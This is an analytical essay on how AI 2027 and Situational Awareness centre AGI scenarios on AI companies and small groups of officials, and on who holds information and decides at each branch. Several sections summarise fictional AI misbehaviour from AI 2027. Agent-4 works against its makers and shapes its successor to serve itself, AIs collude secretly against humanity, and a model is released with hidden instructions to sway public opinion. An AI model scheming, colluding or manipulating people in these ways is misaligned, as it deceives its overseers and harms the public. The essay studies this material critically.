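# Frontier AI companies as protagonists in AGI forecasting scenarios

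## What AGI scenarios are and what makes a company the protagonist

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Some of the best-known attempts to think through how it might arrive are scenarios, which are detailed, chronological stories of one possible future, with dates and characters. Two unusually widely read examples are Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. Both describe events largely from inside a leading AI company and the government offices closest to it. Regulators, courts, customers and the general public mostly have minor roles.

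Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Internal deployment is such a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it. Whether this counts as deployment can affect what outsiders learn about a model. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain has promised to share its models with a British government institute before deploying them. OpenBrain counts only release to outsiders as deployment, so British officials hear nothing about a model that the company is already running in 200,000 copies.

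Internal deployment matters most when the work is AI research, because a model can then help to build its successor. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this help with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but excludes growth in computing power, which they credit with about half of all AI progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress only about 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence, lasts nine months in one of the scenario's two endings, from March to December 2027, though Kokotajlo and colleagues thought a pace up to about five times slower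 or faster was also plausible.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives a probability or a date. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can check such a forecast later, but it doesn't describe who did what along the way. A scenario does, and each detail it adds makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story has ten events, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen as told is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent.

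*AI 2027* sits awkwardly between the two. Its writers call it "one of many possible futures" but also say that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They wrote the story up to mid-2025, took that as given, wrote the next stretch, and continued to an ending; then they scrapped the draft and did it again. The title misled some readers, and in November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI at publication, while their medians were somewhat later. If the probabilities decline slowly over later decades, the most likely year comes before the median, the date by which AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. In the story, a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, only faster and cheaper, arrives in March 2027. Eli Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030. They also consider the story much better grounded up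 to the end of 2026 than afterwards, when AI-assisted research changes the trends they were extrapolating. The story's decisive events all happen after 2026.

A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI as defence planners treat a conflict over Taiwan, by picking futures that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for, and planning for them without waiting for agreement on the probabilities. (Language models drafted most of the review's text and researchers checked it. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* is among the people thanked for feedback.) They also explain that officials have made so little use of forecasts because a minister who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns almost nothing about which action would change it. A scenario with two endings addresses that problem, since its writer has to decide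 where the endings diverge and who makes the choice between them, which makes the choice of protagonist part of the prediction.

### Capability, deployment and social change

People who forecast "AGI" are often forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when widely used products or workflows include it. The system's measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states come later still. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

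The length of time between these moments is open to dispute. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might speed up its own deployment. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In parts of their review, they attribute this 69-year gap partly to the time that deployment takes, but elsewhere they list it as an effect of how the survey framed its questions, which makes it poor evidence about delay.

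Each of these moments involves different people. While a capability exists only inside a company, only the staff and any officials they have briefed can act on it. Deployment brings in customers, competitors, regulators and judges, and social change brings in workers and voters. The milestones in *AI 2027* are all capabilities, and the forecast behind them is for when OpenBrain will develop a superhuman coder internally. A scenario organised around such milestones will almost inevitably centre on a company. However, a date for AGI cannot settle whether the other groups would get involved too late to matter.

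### Who wrote the two scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him that April. By his account, as related in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the text, so he had a financial interest in the subject. The text is 165 pages and about 50,000 words long, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Much of it is argument, but it also tells a story that ends in a government AGI project. Aschenbrenner writes that he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and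 "SF-gossip". He estimated that perhaps "a few hundred people" understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, and he counted himself among them.

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, was the first major release of a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in a livelier style, according to the project's *About Us* page. Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI until what Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "dramatic split" in mid-2024. Lifland came from forecasting and AI robustness research, Larsen from AI safety research and advocacy, and Dean was still a student at Harvard. None of these three has a job at OpenAI listed in his biography, and Kokotajlo is still the only person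 with one on a later team page. Two of the six writers behind the scenarios had therefore worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, and another who wrote his text alone. Kokotajlo's team also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play companies, governments or AIs in an unfolding scenario.

### A test for the protagonist

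The protagonist of a story is the actor whose viewpoint it follows and whose choices change its direction. A company can appear throughout a story without being its protagonist. A reader can apply this definition to a whole scenario by asking three questions.

- Viewpoint: whose meetings does the reader sit in on, and whose worries does the reader share?
- Information: who knows most about the AI's abilities and faults when the important decisions fall due?
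- Branch: whose choice, had it gone the other way, would have led to a different ending?

In an invented scenario, a company called Halden trains a model that can run a power grid better than human engineers. The story opens in Halden's offices, where the staff watch the test results come in. The energy regulator receives a summary that omits two failed tests. Halden's chief executive can sell the model to grid operators in the spring or hold it back for a year. Selling it leads to a blackout in July, while holding it back lets the staff find the fault first. Halden is the protagonist on every count because the story is told from its viewpoint, it knows more than the regulator, and its decision determines the outcome.

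Now suppose that grid operators need a licence to use the model, and that the plot branches on whether the regulator grants one. Halden keeps the viewpoint and still knows more than anyone else, but the regulator now controls the branch and has to decide based on a doctored summary. Opening the story in a grid operator's control room would take the viewpoint from Halden as well, but this would change only how the story is told, so no evidence could show that it was the wrong place to begin. Whether grid operators need a licence is a question of fact. Claims about who has the information and who controls the branch are claims about how the world works, and readers can check them against laws, contracts and what companies and officials have done.

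A story has an insider-determined outcome when both claims point to people inside a company or its circle of officials, and outsiders cannot act in time. AI 2027 dramatises this kind of outcome and also predicts it. Its accompanying summary says that the public will probably not know what the best AI can do as superintelligence approaches, and that this will leave "little oversight over pivotal decisions" by a small group of company leaders and officials.

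Applying the test requires care. "The company" may be a chief executive, a safety team and a board who want different things, and it matters which of them makes the decision at the branch point. The AI may have more information about its own faults than any human in the story. A protagonist also need not be admirable, because a scenario can centre on a company to warn against it.

The idea of a leading AI project contending with rivals and governments predates both scenarios. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to "dictate the future", as Katja Grace puts it in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her summary of the chapter. The project need not be a company. Bostrom distinguished the people who work on it from the people who control it, and thought that states which saw the leap coming might monitor the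 project or take it over. Brundage's review of the book, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, cites the economist Robin Hanson's objection that innovation happens in too many places for one project to outpace the world. Tegmark (2017) opened *Life 3.0* with a story in which the project is inside a company. In the version that Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man*, the Omega Team hides its AI from most of its colleagues, and the chief executive warns that governments would shut the team down or steal its code. The story is told from the team's viewpoint, and outsiders can hardly make any decisions because they don't know there is anything to decide. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) already used the year-by-year method of *AI 2027*, but spread the action among many actors. In its version of 2022, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have similar models, and much of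 the later story concerns propagandists, censors, governments and the hundreds of millions of people who talk to chatbots.

A career at OpenAI can't fully explain why scenarios centre on a company, since Bostrom and Tegmark were academics. Kokotajlo's stories do fit the suspicion that working there narrowed his view, because he wrote the one with many actors at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and the one about OpenBrain after he had worked at OpenAI. But the two stories also cover different periods, and the cast may narrow because the story has reached takeoff, regardless of who writes it. The earlier story, *What 2026 looks like*, stops in 2026, before AI takes over AI research, and Kokotajlo explained in a later comment on it that takeoff began in an unfinished draft of 2027.

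## Who decides what in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a series of AI models, each of which helps build the next. OpenBrain, the leading American company, finishes Agent-1 in late 2025 and has Agent-4 by September 2027. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain's safety team begins to suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. In October a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, AI has killed almost everyone by the end of 2030. In the other, a few Americans control a superintelligence and use it mostly for good.

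The table lists the thirteen decisions that most advance the plot before the split. Outsiders are everyone except OpenBrain and its circle of American officials. The months are those given in the scenario, and they already look early. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

| Month | Decision | Who takes it | Who knows | What outsiders do |
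|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research | OpenBrain | OpenBrain, which assures the government that its new model will refuse malicious requests | Rivals spend heavily on data centres |
| Early 2026 | Release Agent-1 | OpenBrain | Everyone | Rivals prompt the release by matching OpenBrain's last public model |
| January 2027 | Keep Agent-2 from the public | OpenBrain | 200 staff, 50 officials and some Chinese spies | Nothing |
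| February 2027 | Put off nationalising OpenBrain | The President, on the advice of tech industry leaders | The cabinet and advisers | Nothing |
| February 2027 | Steal Agent-2 | China's leaders | OpenBrain, which notices and tells the White House | China succeeds; Russia also tries, but too late |
| May 2027 | Leave Britain uninformed about Agent-3 by counting only outside release as "deployment" | OpenBrain | The President and his advisers, from a briefing | Nothing |
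| July 2027 | Let OpenBrain carry on without new regulation | The President | Rivals, who can see that they are falling behind | Rivals lobby for immediate rules, too late |
| July 2027 | Release Agent-3-mini | OpenBrain | Everyone, though the full Agent-3 stays in-house | Evaluators get a week to test it and find it extremely dangerous |
| August 2027 | Press on with the race against China | The White House | Officials in the secret circle | China seeks an arms control treaty and gets nowhere |
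| September 2027 | Keep using Agent-4 despite the safety team's warning | OpenBrain's leaders | The safety team and the leaders | Nothing |
| October 2027 | Leak the warning to *The New York Times* | An insider | The public, for the first time | Congress issues subpoenas; foreign leaders demand a pause |
| October 2027 | Create an Oversight Committee by extending a defence contract | The White House and OpenBrain | The public, which hears that oversight now exists | They have no seats on it |
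| October 2027 | Keep using Agent-4 or slow down | The Oversight Committee, by 6–4 either way | The committee and the researchers who brief it | Many press for a halt |

OpenBrain makes six of these decisions alone, the President or the White House makes three, and the company and the government make two together. The other two are the theft and the leak. No court, legislature, customer or allied government makes any. Another reader might divide up the plot differently and add, for instance, China's decision in mid-2026 to pool its AI research, or the cyberattacks the President orders in retaliation for the theft. Those additions would increase only the number of decisions made by national leaders.

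Only 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials know everything Agent-2 can do. Of the employees, 140 work on making models more capable and ten on alignment, which means getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend. The officials include 15 from the White House and five from the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. In May, the company's contract with the Department of Defense starts to require security clearances, and some employees in this group who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their influence because they might become whistleblowers.

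AI 2027 casts doubt on OpenBrain's stated reasons for secrecy. The company justifies withholding Agent-2 by citing its dangers, a choice the scenario describes with the word "responsibly" in quotation marks. OpenBrain also wants to concentrate on its own research, and it has little reason to sell the model yet because further training is still improving it. Safety researchers have worried for years that AI research done by AI inside a company would become too fast for people to follow. A note on an earlier chapter points out the irony that OpenBrain uses this same danger to justify telling the public less.

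### The White House as the only check

OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute in February 2027. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which *AI 2027* calls "basically the only actor that can stop them now". In a footnote, *AI 2027* dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The White House can also do the company favours, such as cutting red tape, overriding state laws and perhaps holding back its competitors.

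The plot of AI 2027 weakens two of the objections to giving Congress a role. After the October leak, Congress is no longer out of the loop, and legislators who call stopping AI their top priority are hardly deferential. Congress is still slow and divided, but how much its slowness matters depends on what happens while it deliberates. In the race ending, only about three months separate Agent-4 from superintelligence. If that took ten times as long, Congress would have two and a half years, which is longer than a full House term. The case for leaving Congress out therefore rests heavily on the forecast of a fast takeoff.

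OpenBrain's dominance is open to question too. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, a mostly admiring reader's list of objections, argues that smaller competitors and start-ups often catch up with a market leader, and that by February 2027 the story has not shown why nobody can catch OpenBrain. One commenter replied that OpenBrain is dominant by definition, because the name stands for whichever company is in front. But that definition doesn't establish how big the lead is. A company only a few weeks ahead would have to worry about its competitors as well as the President. The scenario starts the others three to nine months behind, and its plot needs a gap of about that size.

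The White House is a weak check because much of what it knows and believes comes from the industry. In February the President defers to advisers from tech companies, who warn that nationalising OpenBrain would destroy what makes it valuable. In July the trailing companies ask for regulation, but OpenBrain has enough support from the President to avoid it. In August he starts to wonder whether the AIs might be flattering him as people do, and OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient. Nobody in the story gives him an independent assessment of Agent-4 before the leak.

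In August, the White House also starts to replace the company as protagonist. Most of that month's chapter follows the President and his officials as they tighten export controls on chips, wiretap OpenBrain employees, and draw up plans to seize rival companies' data centres or bomb Chinese ones. OpenBrain still has better information than they do and still runs the model, but from October the government shares control of the decision that splits the scenario into its branches. The short summary published with AI 2027 attributes this decision to OpenBrain and senior defence officials, who "stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down".

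### A committee set up by contract

The article in *The New York Times* describes an AI that could help make biological weapons, do most white-collar jobs and persuade people unusually well, and that may be out of its makers' control. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress and a private company's power, now takes more control of OpenBrain without going through Congress. It amends the defence contract that OpenBrain has had since 2026 and sets up a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees. Officials consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but drop the idea when the staff protest.

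In *AI 2027*, a contract creates the world's most important oversight body, and a contract needs only the agreement of its two parties. A law would have needed a majority in both houses of Congress, and a federal agency making a new rule would usually have had to ask the public for comments first.

*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* makes one of its sharper objections to the timing. The critic had never seen the White House notice a problem, make a plan, gather ten people and complete a committee vote within one month, and suggested a more believable version in which the President privately consults nine others and goes with the majority. That would keep the plot's pace, but it would also make the President the decision-maker. The objection also applies to how the scenario treats Congress. The executive branch does usually move faster than a legislature, but AI 2027 has it create and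 run a new institution in weeks without letting anyone else move unusually fast.

Some researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned, with goals other than those its makers intended, and that the whole project now depends on it. They want to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that China's leading company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

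The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. If the same ten people vote in both, only two of them have to change their minds to determine whether humanity survives. AI 2027 doesn't say who the two are, or whether they work for the company or the government. The writers started with the race ending because it seemed the most plausible to them, then went back to the branch point and looked for the most likely way that people could stay in control. They don't offer either ending as a plan, though they think slowing down is the better choice.

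### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and the company starts using Agent-5 internally in November. The committee takes the lack of bad news as a reason to give Agent-5 more freedom.

People still have decisions to make at this point. China's leader, who has seen evidence that AIs may turn on their makers, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees. This is the clearest case in *AI 2027* of insiders overruling most of the public on a question it knows about, so secrecy can't fully explain why insiders get their way. The President has the authority to decide, and nobody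 can make him use it differently in the time available.

By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5, and most of those with access talk to it for hours a day. AI 2027 calls December probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. Agent-5 is by then the protagonist in every sense, since the story has followed its plans since October, it knows more than anyone about its own aims, and its choices determine what happens. Officials, executives and voters are in much the same position because none of them can see what it is doing.

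The insiders who won the vote in October 2027 have real control for about two months, and humans make few decisions in the rest of the ending. Agent-5 is released to the public in 2028, runs a growing economy of robots and factories, and helps persuade the US military to remove people from its decision-making. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that both governments welcome, but the two AIs have made a deal that benefits them and harms humans. In 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

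### The slowdown ending

Here the committee votes to slow down because of "immense public pressure" and its members' own fear of misalignment. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which makes its team about five times as large and reduces groupthink. The researchers find enough evidence to convince the company's leaders to shut down Agent-4, and the team starts again with Safer, a less capable series of models whose reasoning people can read.

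OpenBrain loses its lead over China because of the slower pace. In November 2027 the President responds by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. He effectively closes the AGI projects of the next five American companies and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The writers had earlier described such a move as a potential "political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. In this ending the chief executives file no lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return they and many of their staff join the merged project. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* calls the scene "bizarre but explicable", partly because people in the industry might expect several competing companies to produce more breakthroughs than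 one. Investors in the five companies would also have reason to object, but none does in the story.

The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, but they hold back mostly because of other insiders. They worry that their allies would betray them, and they don't want to deceive the alignment team that is trying to save their lives. The committee also makes a plot harder by requiring all members to approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave, and by letting every member read every other member's conversations with it.

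Outside opinion does limit the committee in March 2028, during the presidential primaries. Its AI, Safer-3, could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and its members support different candidates. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. They also expect that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if the committee chose the next president, and this expectation is enough to restrain them without any of those groups having to act.

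The AIs gradually become protagonists in this ending too, though with human consent. In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3 for strategies towards China and picks the most confrontational one. By June, AIs on both sides are steering the summit talks. In July the Chinese AI secretly offers a deal to Safer-4, the first American superintelligence, and the two agree on how to divide the resources of space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, so when both governments approve a public treaty, only the White House knows what it is agreeing to.

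Control over the AIs becomes an election issue in September. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control them. The Vice President, who is the administration's candidate, answers that Congress would be much too slow, the same reason AI 2027 gives in its footnote about February 2027. Most voters accept this, and he wins in November after trailing badly in March. But the voters' judgment is not entirely their own, because in May the government released a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve public feeling about AI.

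An appendix to *AI 2027* argues that the committee must eventually either hand control to democratic institutions or use the AIs to subvert them, and it treats both outcomes as plausible. Congress could do little if every AI in the government, the economy and the military opposed it. If the committee were split, neither side could count on the AIs, and members who favoured democracy could alert Congress, which might then take over. Even the return of power to elected representatives therefore depends on an argument among insiders, which the appendix suggests would probably have been settled in 2028, long before the public noticed.

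### What the outsiders do

*AI 2027* depicts public opposition to AI, but OpenBrain's unpopularity never takes a decision away from the insiders. Ten thousand people march against AI in Washington in late 2026. In July 2027, 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove, a net rating of −35 per cent, which falls towards −40 in August. By October, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. In the slowdown ending, the company's net rating is still about −20 per cent in March 2028, when most of the public want AI to stop and every candidate promises to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders.

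Congress issues subpoenas in October 2027, but the story describes no testimony. The only measure AI 2027 credits to Congress by name is a set of COVID-style payments to displaced workers in the slowdown ending, which respond to the effects of AI without changing any decisions about it. Allied governments have even less influence. Britain and the European Union know nothing about Agent-3 in May, and America's closest intelligence partners get limited access in August as a gesture of goodwill. In October, European leaders accuse the United States of having created a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the summits achieve nothing.

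China is the main exception among foreign governments. Soldiers and intelligence officers join OpenBrain's security team because China steals Agent-2. DeepCent is close behind OpenBrain, which is the main argument for continuing development in September, October and November 2027 and, in the slowdown ending, the reason for the merger. China makes few of the decisions that drive the American plot, but without a Chinese competitor two or three months behind, the people who want to slow down would win most of their arguments.

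No judge rules on anything in either ending of AI 2027. Courts come up when the scenario explains why they can't stop OpenBrain and why nobody sues over the merger, and when the committee worries about how they would react to its meddling in an election. The merger is the most revealing case, because it can go through without a judge only if the heads of five companies all give up the chance to sue. AI 2027 secures this by giving them a say in decisions. If even one refused, the dispute could go to court, and the plot has no role for courts.

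It is harder to say what customers and investors decide, because the plot depends on them but rarely shows them making a choice. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the studies behind the scenario, projects OpenBrain's annual revenue at $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. Computing alone would cost $16 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion in those years, so revenue would fall short of computing costs in 2025 and exceed them in 2026. A chart in the online version of *AI 2027* shows revenue of only $35 billion for 2026 against the same $40 billion in costs, so investors would have to cover the gap for a second year. They seem willing to, since the company's value reaches $1 trillion early in the story.

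Customers would quickly have to change how they work. *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario, examines how the real OpenAI could reach annualised revenue of about $100 billion by mid-2027. The only route it finds is a new business in agents, AIs that do whole jobs or large parts of them with little supervision. Revenue from agents would have to grow from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion, two-thirds of the total, in about two years. Consumer subscriptions would bring in another $14.5 billion and tools for office workers $17.4 billion.

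These sums are hard to reconcile with the secrecy in the plot. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself from January 2027 and releases nothing stronger than its 2026 models until Agent-3-mini in July, although AI 2027 says it skips minor releases. Much of the $100 billion would have to come from employers who hand large parts of their work to older models. If those employers took longer to trust the agents, or to reorganise around them, OpenBrain would need more money from investors or would have to sell its better models sooner. Either would give outsiders a say over the timetable. AI 2027 projects this demand as a single trend, although it depends on separate decisions by thousands of businesses.

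Competition for those customers does affect OpenBrain's decisions. It releases Agent-1 after rivals match its previous model, and Agent-3-mini after rivals come close to its earlier internal system and start to lobby against the company. Both releases show the public more of what AI can do. The leak has a larger effect, because the safety team's memo changes little while it stays within the company. The White House was already worried, but it creates the committee only after the story is in the newspaper, so without the press there might have been no vote in October.

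The two endings of AI 2027 offer a rough test of how much outsiders influence the outcome. Both follow the same leak, subpoenas, foreign summits and public anger, and they diverge only in how the committee votes. Public pressure is one of the stated reasons for the vote to slow down, but the same pressure doesn't prevent the vote to continue. In this plot, outsiders can force the committee to decide and can make one option more attractive, but insiders make the choice. The outcome still depends on outsiders more than a list of who voted would suggest.

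Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in its published style, drew the stronger conclusion in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, speaking only for himself. He argued that if AI develops this fast, there will be no time for a grassroots safety campaign or even legislation, and safety will depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team and how much its ordinary employees are prepared to "grumble/revolt". He supposed that national security officials could object too, but he didn't expect them to. He therefore opposed campaigns to get safety-minded people to quit AI companies, though he said he had not checked this advice with experts.

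Alexander's own story only partly supports his argument. The employees' one successful revolt keeps the chief executive in his job, and he then argues for continuing at almost full speed. The alignment team loses its argument inside the company in September and gets a second hearing because someone goes to the press. It finally proves its case alongside dozens of colleagues who were outsiders a few weeks earlier. In the same essay, Alexander allowed that involving anyone beyond the first few insiders could bring big gains. His example was making companies publish their safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe to use, so that hundreds of people could check them instead of tens. Nobody in either ending tries this before October 2027. Publishing a safety case for Agent-4 before then would have shown Congress and Britain that the model existed.

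## Situational Awareness: from company insiders to a government project

In *AI 2027*, the government takes only a share in running OpenBrain. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the American state to go much further. His central prediction is that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which he calls The Project, and that the leading companies will merge into it. The essay has no characters or monthly chapters, but it gives a dated sequence of events. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he calls this the "single most likely scenario" for the rest of the decade, though he expects to have got important parts of it wrong.

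### Why he expects a takeover

Aschenbrenner starts from trends that he thinks only a few hundred people take seriously. The computing power behind the leading models has grown about threefold a year, and better algorithms have contributed a roughly equal gain. Together these amount to about a tenfold gain each year, not counting the improvement from turning chatbots into agents. He concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then automate AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress, at least a 100,000-fold gain, into a year or less.

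Situational Awareness argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a lead in superintelligence would decide wars. It draws a comparison with the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. If superintelligence packed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of a year or two could matter as much. The essay acknowledges that unknown frictions might slow this down, but still expects older militaries to be hopelessly outclassed within years.

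That makes theft the most urgent problem. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* distinguishes model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, from algorithmic secrets, the methods for building one. The secrets need protection first, because companies were already working out the methods for AGI in 2024. Aschenbrenner estimated that stealing them could help China as much as making its computing cluster ten or more times larger. Yet thousands of people had access to them, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind rated its own protection of weights at level 0, on a scale where level 4 gives some chance of stopping theft by the most capable states. Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest. Outsiders can hardly check this, since a successful theft would normally stay secret.

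Companies could fix some of their security problems themselves. Aschenbrenner points out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But an AI company that accepted a 10 per cent slowdown for better security would fall behind competitors that didn't, even though the country would gain if they all accepted it. He thinks only the government has the expertise and the legal powers, such as threatening leakers with prison, to withstand an all-out Chinese effort to steal AI secrets. An unnamed security expert he cites estimated that it would take more or less a government project to get the chance of theft below 10 per cent.

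This is a good argument for putting the government in charge of security, but a weaker one for letting it decide what to train and when to stop, since officials could guard a data centre without running the research inside it. To justify government control of the research, Aschenbrenner also needs the claim that "no startup can handle superintelligence", which he defends in part IV of Situational Awareness, *The Project*. He argues that competing companies might race through takeoff when they ought to slow down, and that their chief executives would hold what amounted to a military weapon.

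Aschenbrenner expects the US government to act late and then very fast. His precedents are Covid, when Congress went from inaction to spending more than 10 per cent of GDP within weeks, and the Manhattan Project. Einstein wrote to the President about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the full-scale effort to build one began only in December 1941. The trigger this time might be an AI that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies. Aschenbrenner doesn't think literal nationalisation is necessary. The companies might "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, on terms like those between the Pentagon and Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, takeoff would be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would follow by 2030.

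Aschenbrenner cites two precedents in which the government stepped in, but these can't show how often it does so. He doesn't weigh cases in which it left a strategic technology with companies, such as advanced chips, which American firms still design and sell under export controls.

### Who knows and who decides

Situational Awareness keeps the viewpoint of AI researchers throughout. Its last chapters address them as "you and your buddies and their buddies", and the chapter on The Project ends by promising to see them in the desert, where the physicists of the Manhattan Project worked. The researchers start with nearly all the information. Officials catch up when frightening demonstrations begin, though they would still need the researchers to interpret what they saw.

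The branch point is harder to locate in *Situational Awareness*, which treats the government takeover as inevitable and not as the choice of anyone in particular. Aschenbrenner leaves open when the government will act, which allies will join and whether the project will be competent, but these depend mostly on the state. He gives one example of the decisions the project's leaders would face. Measurements of the AI's alignment are ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months might resolve the doubt, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The committee in *AI 2027* faces much the same choice in October 2027. Aschenbrenner assigns the decision to a "sane chain of command" and admits that hardly anyone has worked out what that would be.

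The protagonist changes from a set of companies to a government, but the group of people involved stays small. Aschenbrenner expects life at the secure site to involve "the same weirdly-small circle" who already spend their weekends together in San Francisco. He adds in Situational Awareness that he probably knows everyone who could plausibly run The Project, or knows someone who does. That is better evidence of whom he knew in June 2024 than of whom a President would appoint. General Leslie Groves, for example, who ran the Manhattan Project, was an army engineer and not one of the physicists who had foreseen the bomb.

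### What is left for everyone else

Congress has a bigger part in *Situational Awareness* than in *AI 2027*, because The Project needs trillions of dollars for chips and power. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the Vice President knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. He doesn't want to repeat that, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. Congress could stop or shrink The Project by refusing to fund it, but Aschenbrenner doesn't consider that possibility, and he gives legislators no say over particular training runs once they have approved the funding.

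*Situational Awareness* lists courts among the institutions that restrain the government, but its scenario includes no lawsuits. It puts quotation marks around the claim that the companies merge voluntarily, and a company or its shareholders might sue over such a merger. *AI 2027* also leaves lawsuits out of its merger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its unanswered questions how a national project could legally absorb other developers and what incentives they would have to join.

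Investors and customers matter most before the takeover. Investors pay for the data centres, while rising sales and share prices help to convince Washington that AGI is close. Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss whether shareholders would vote on the merger or what they would get for their stakes, even though he has his own investment fund. Customers have to wait until "the initial peril has passed", when companies can sell civilian versions of their systems, much as Boeing built bombers for the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner.

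Aschenbrenner suggests that allies might get a real veto, modeled on the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against others without mutual consent. Britain would join because DeepMind is there, and Japan and South Korea because they are part of the chip supply chain. But the Quebec Agreement was a secret pact between two leaders, so a copy of it would give a few more heads of government a say and exclude their parliaments. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, other countries would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own attempts to build it. He calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful" because either side could gain too much by breaking it.

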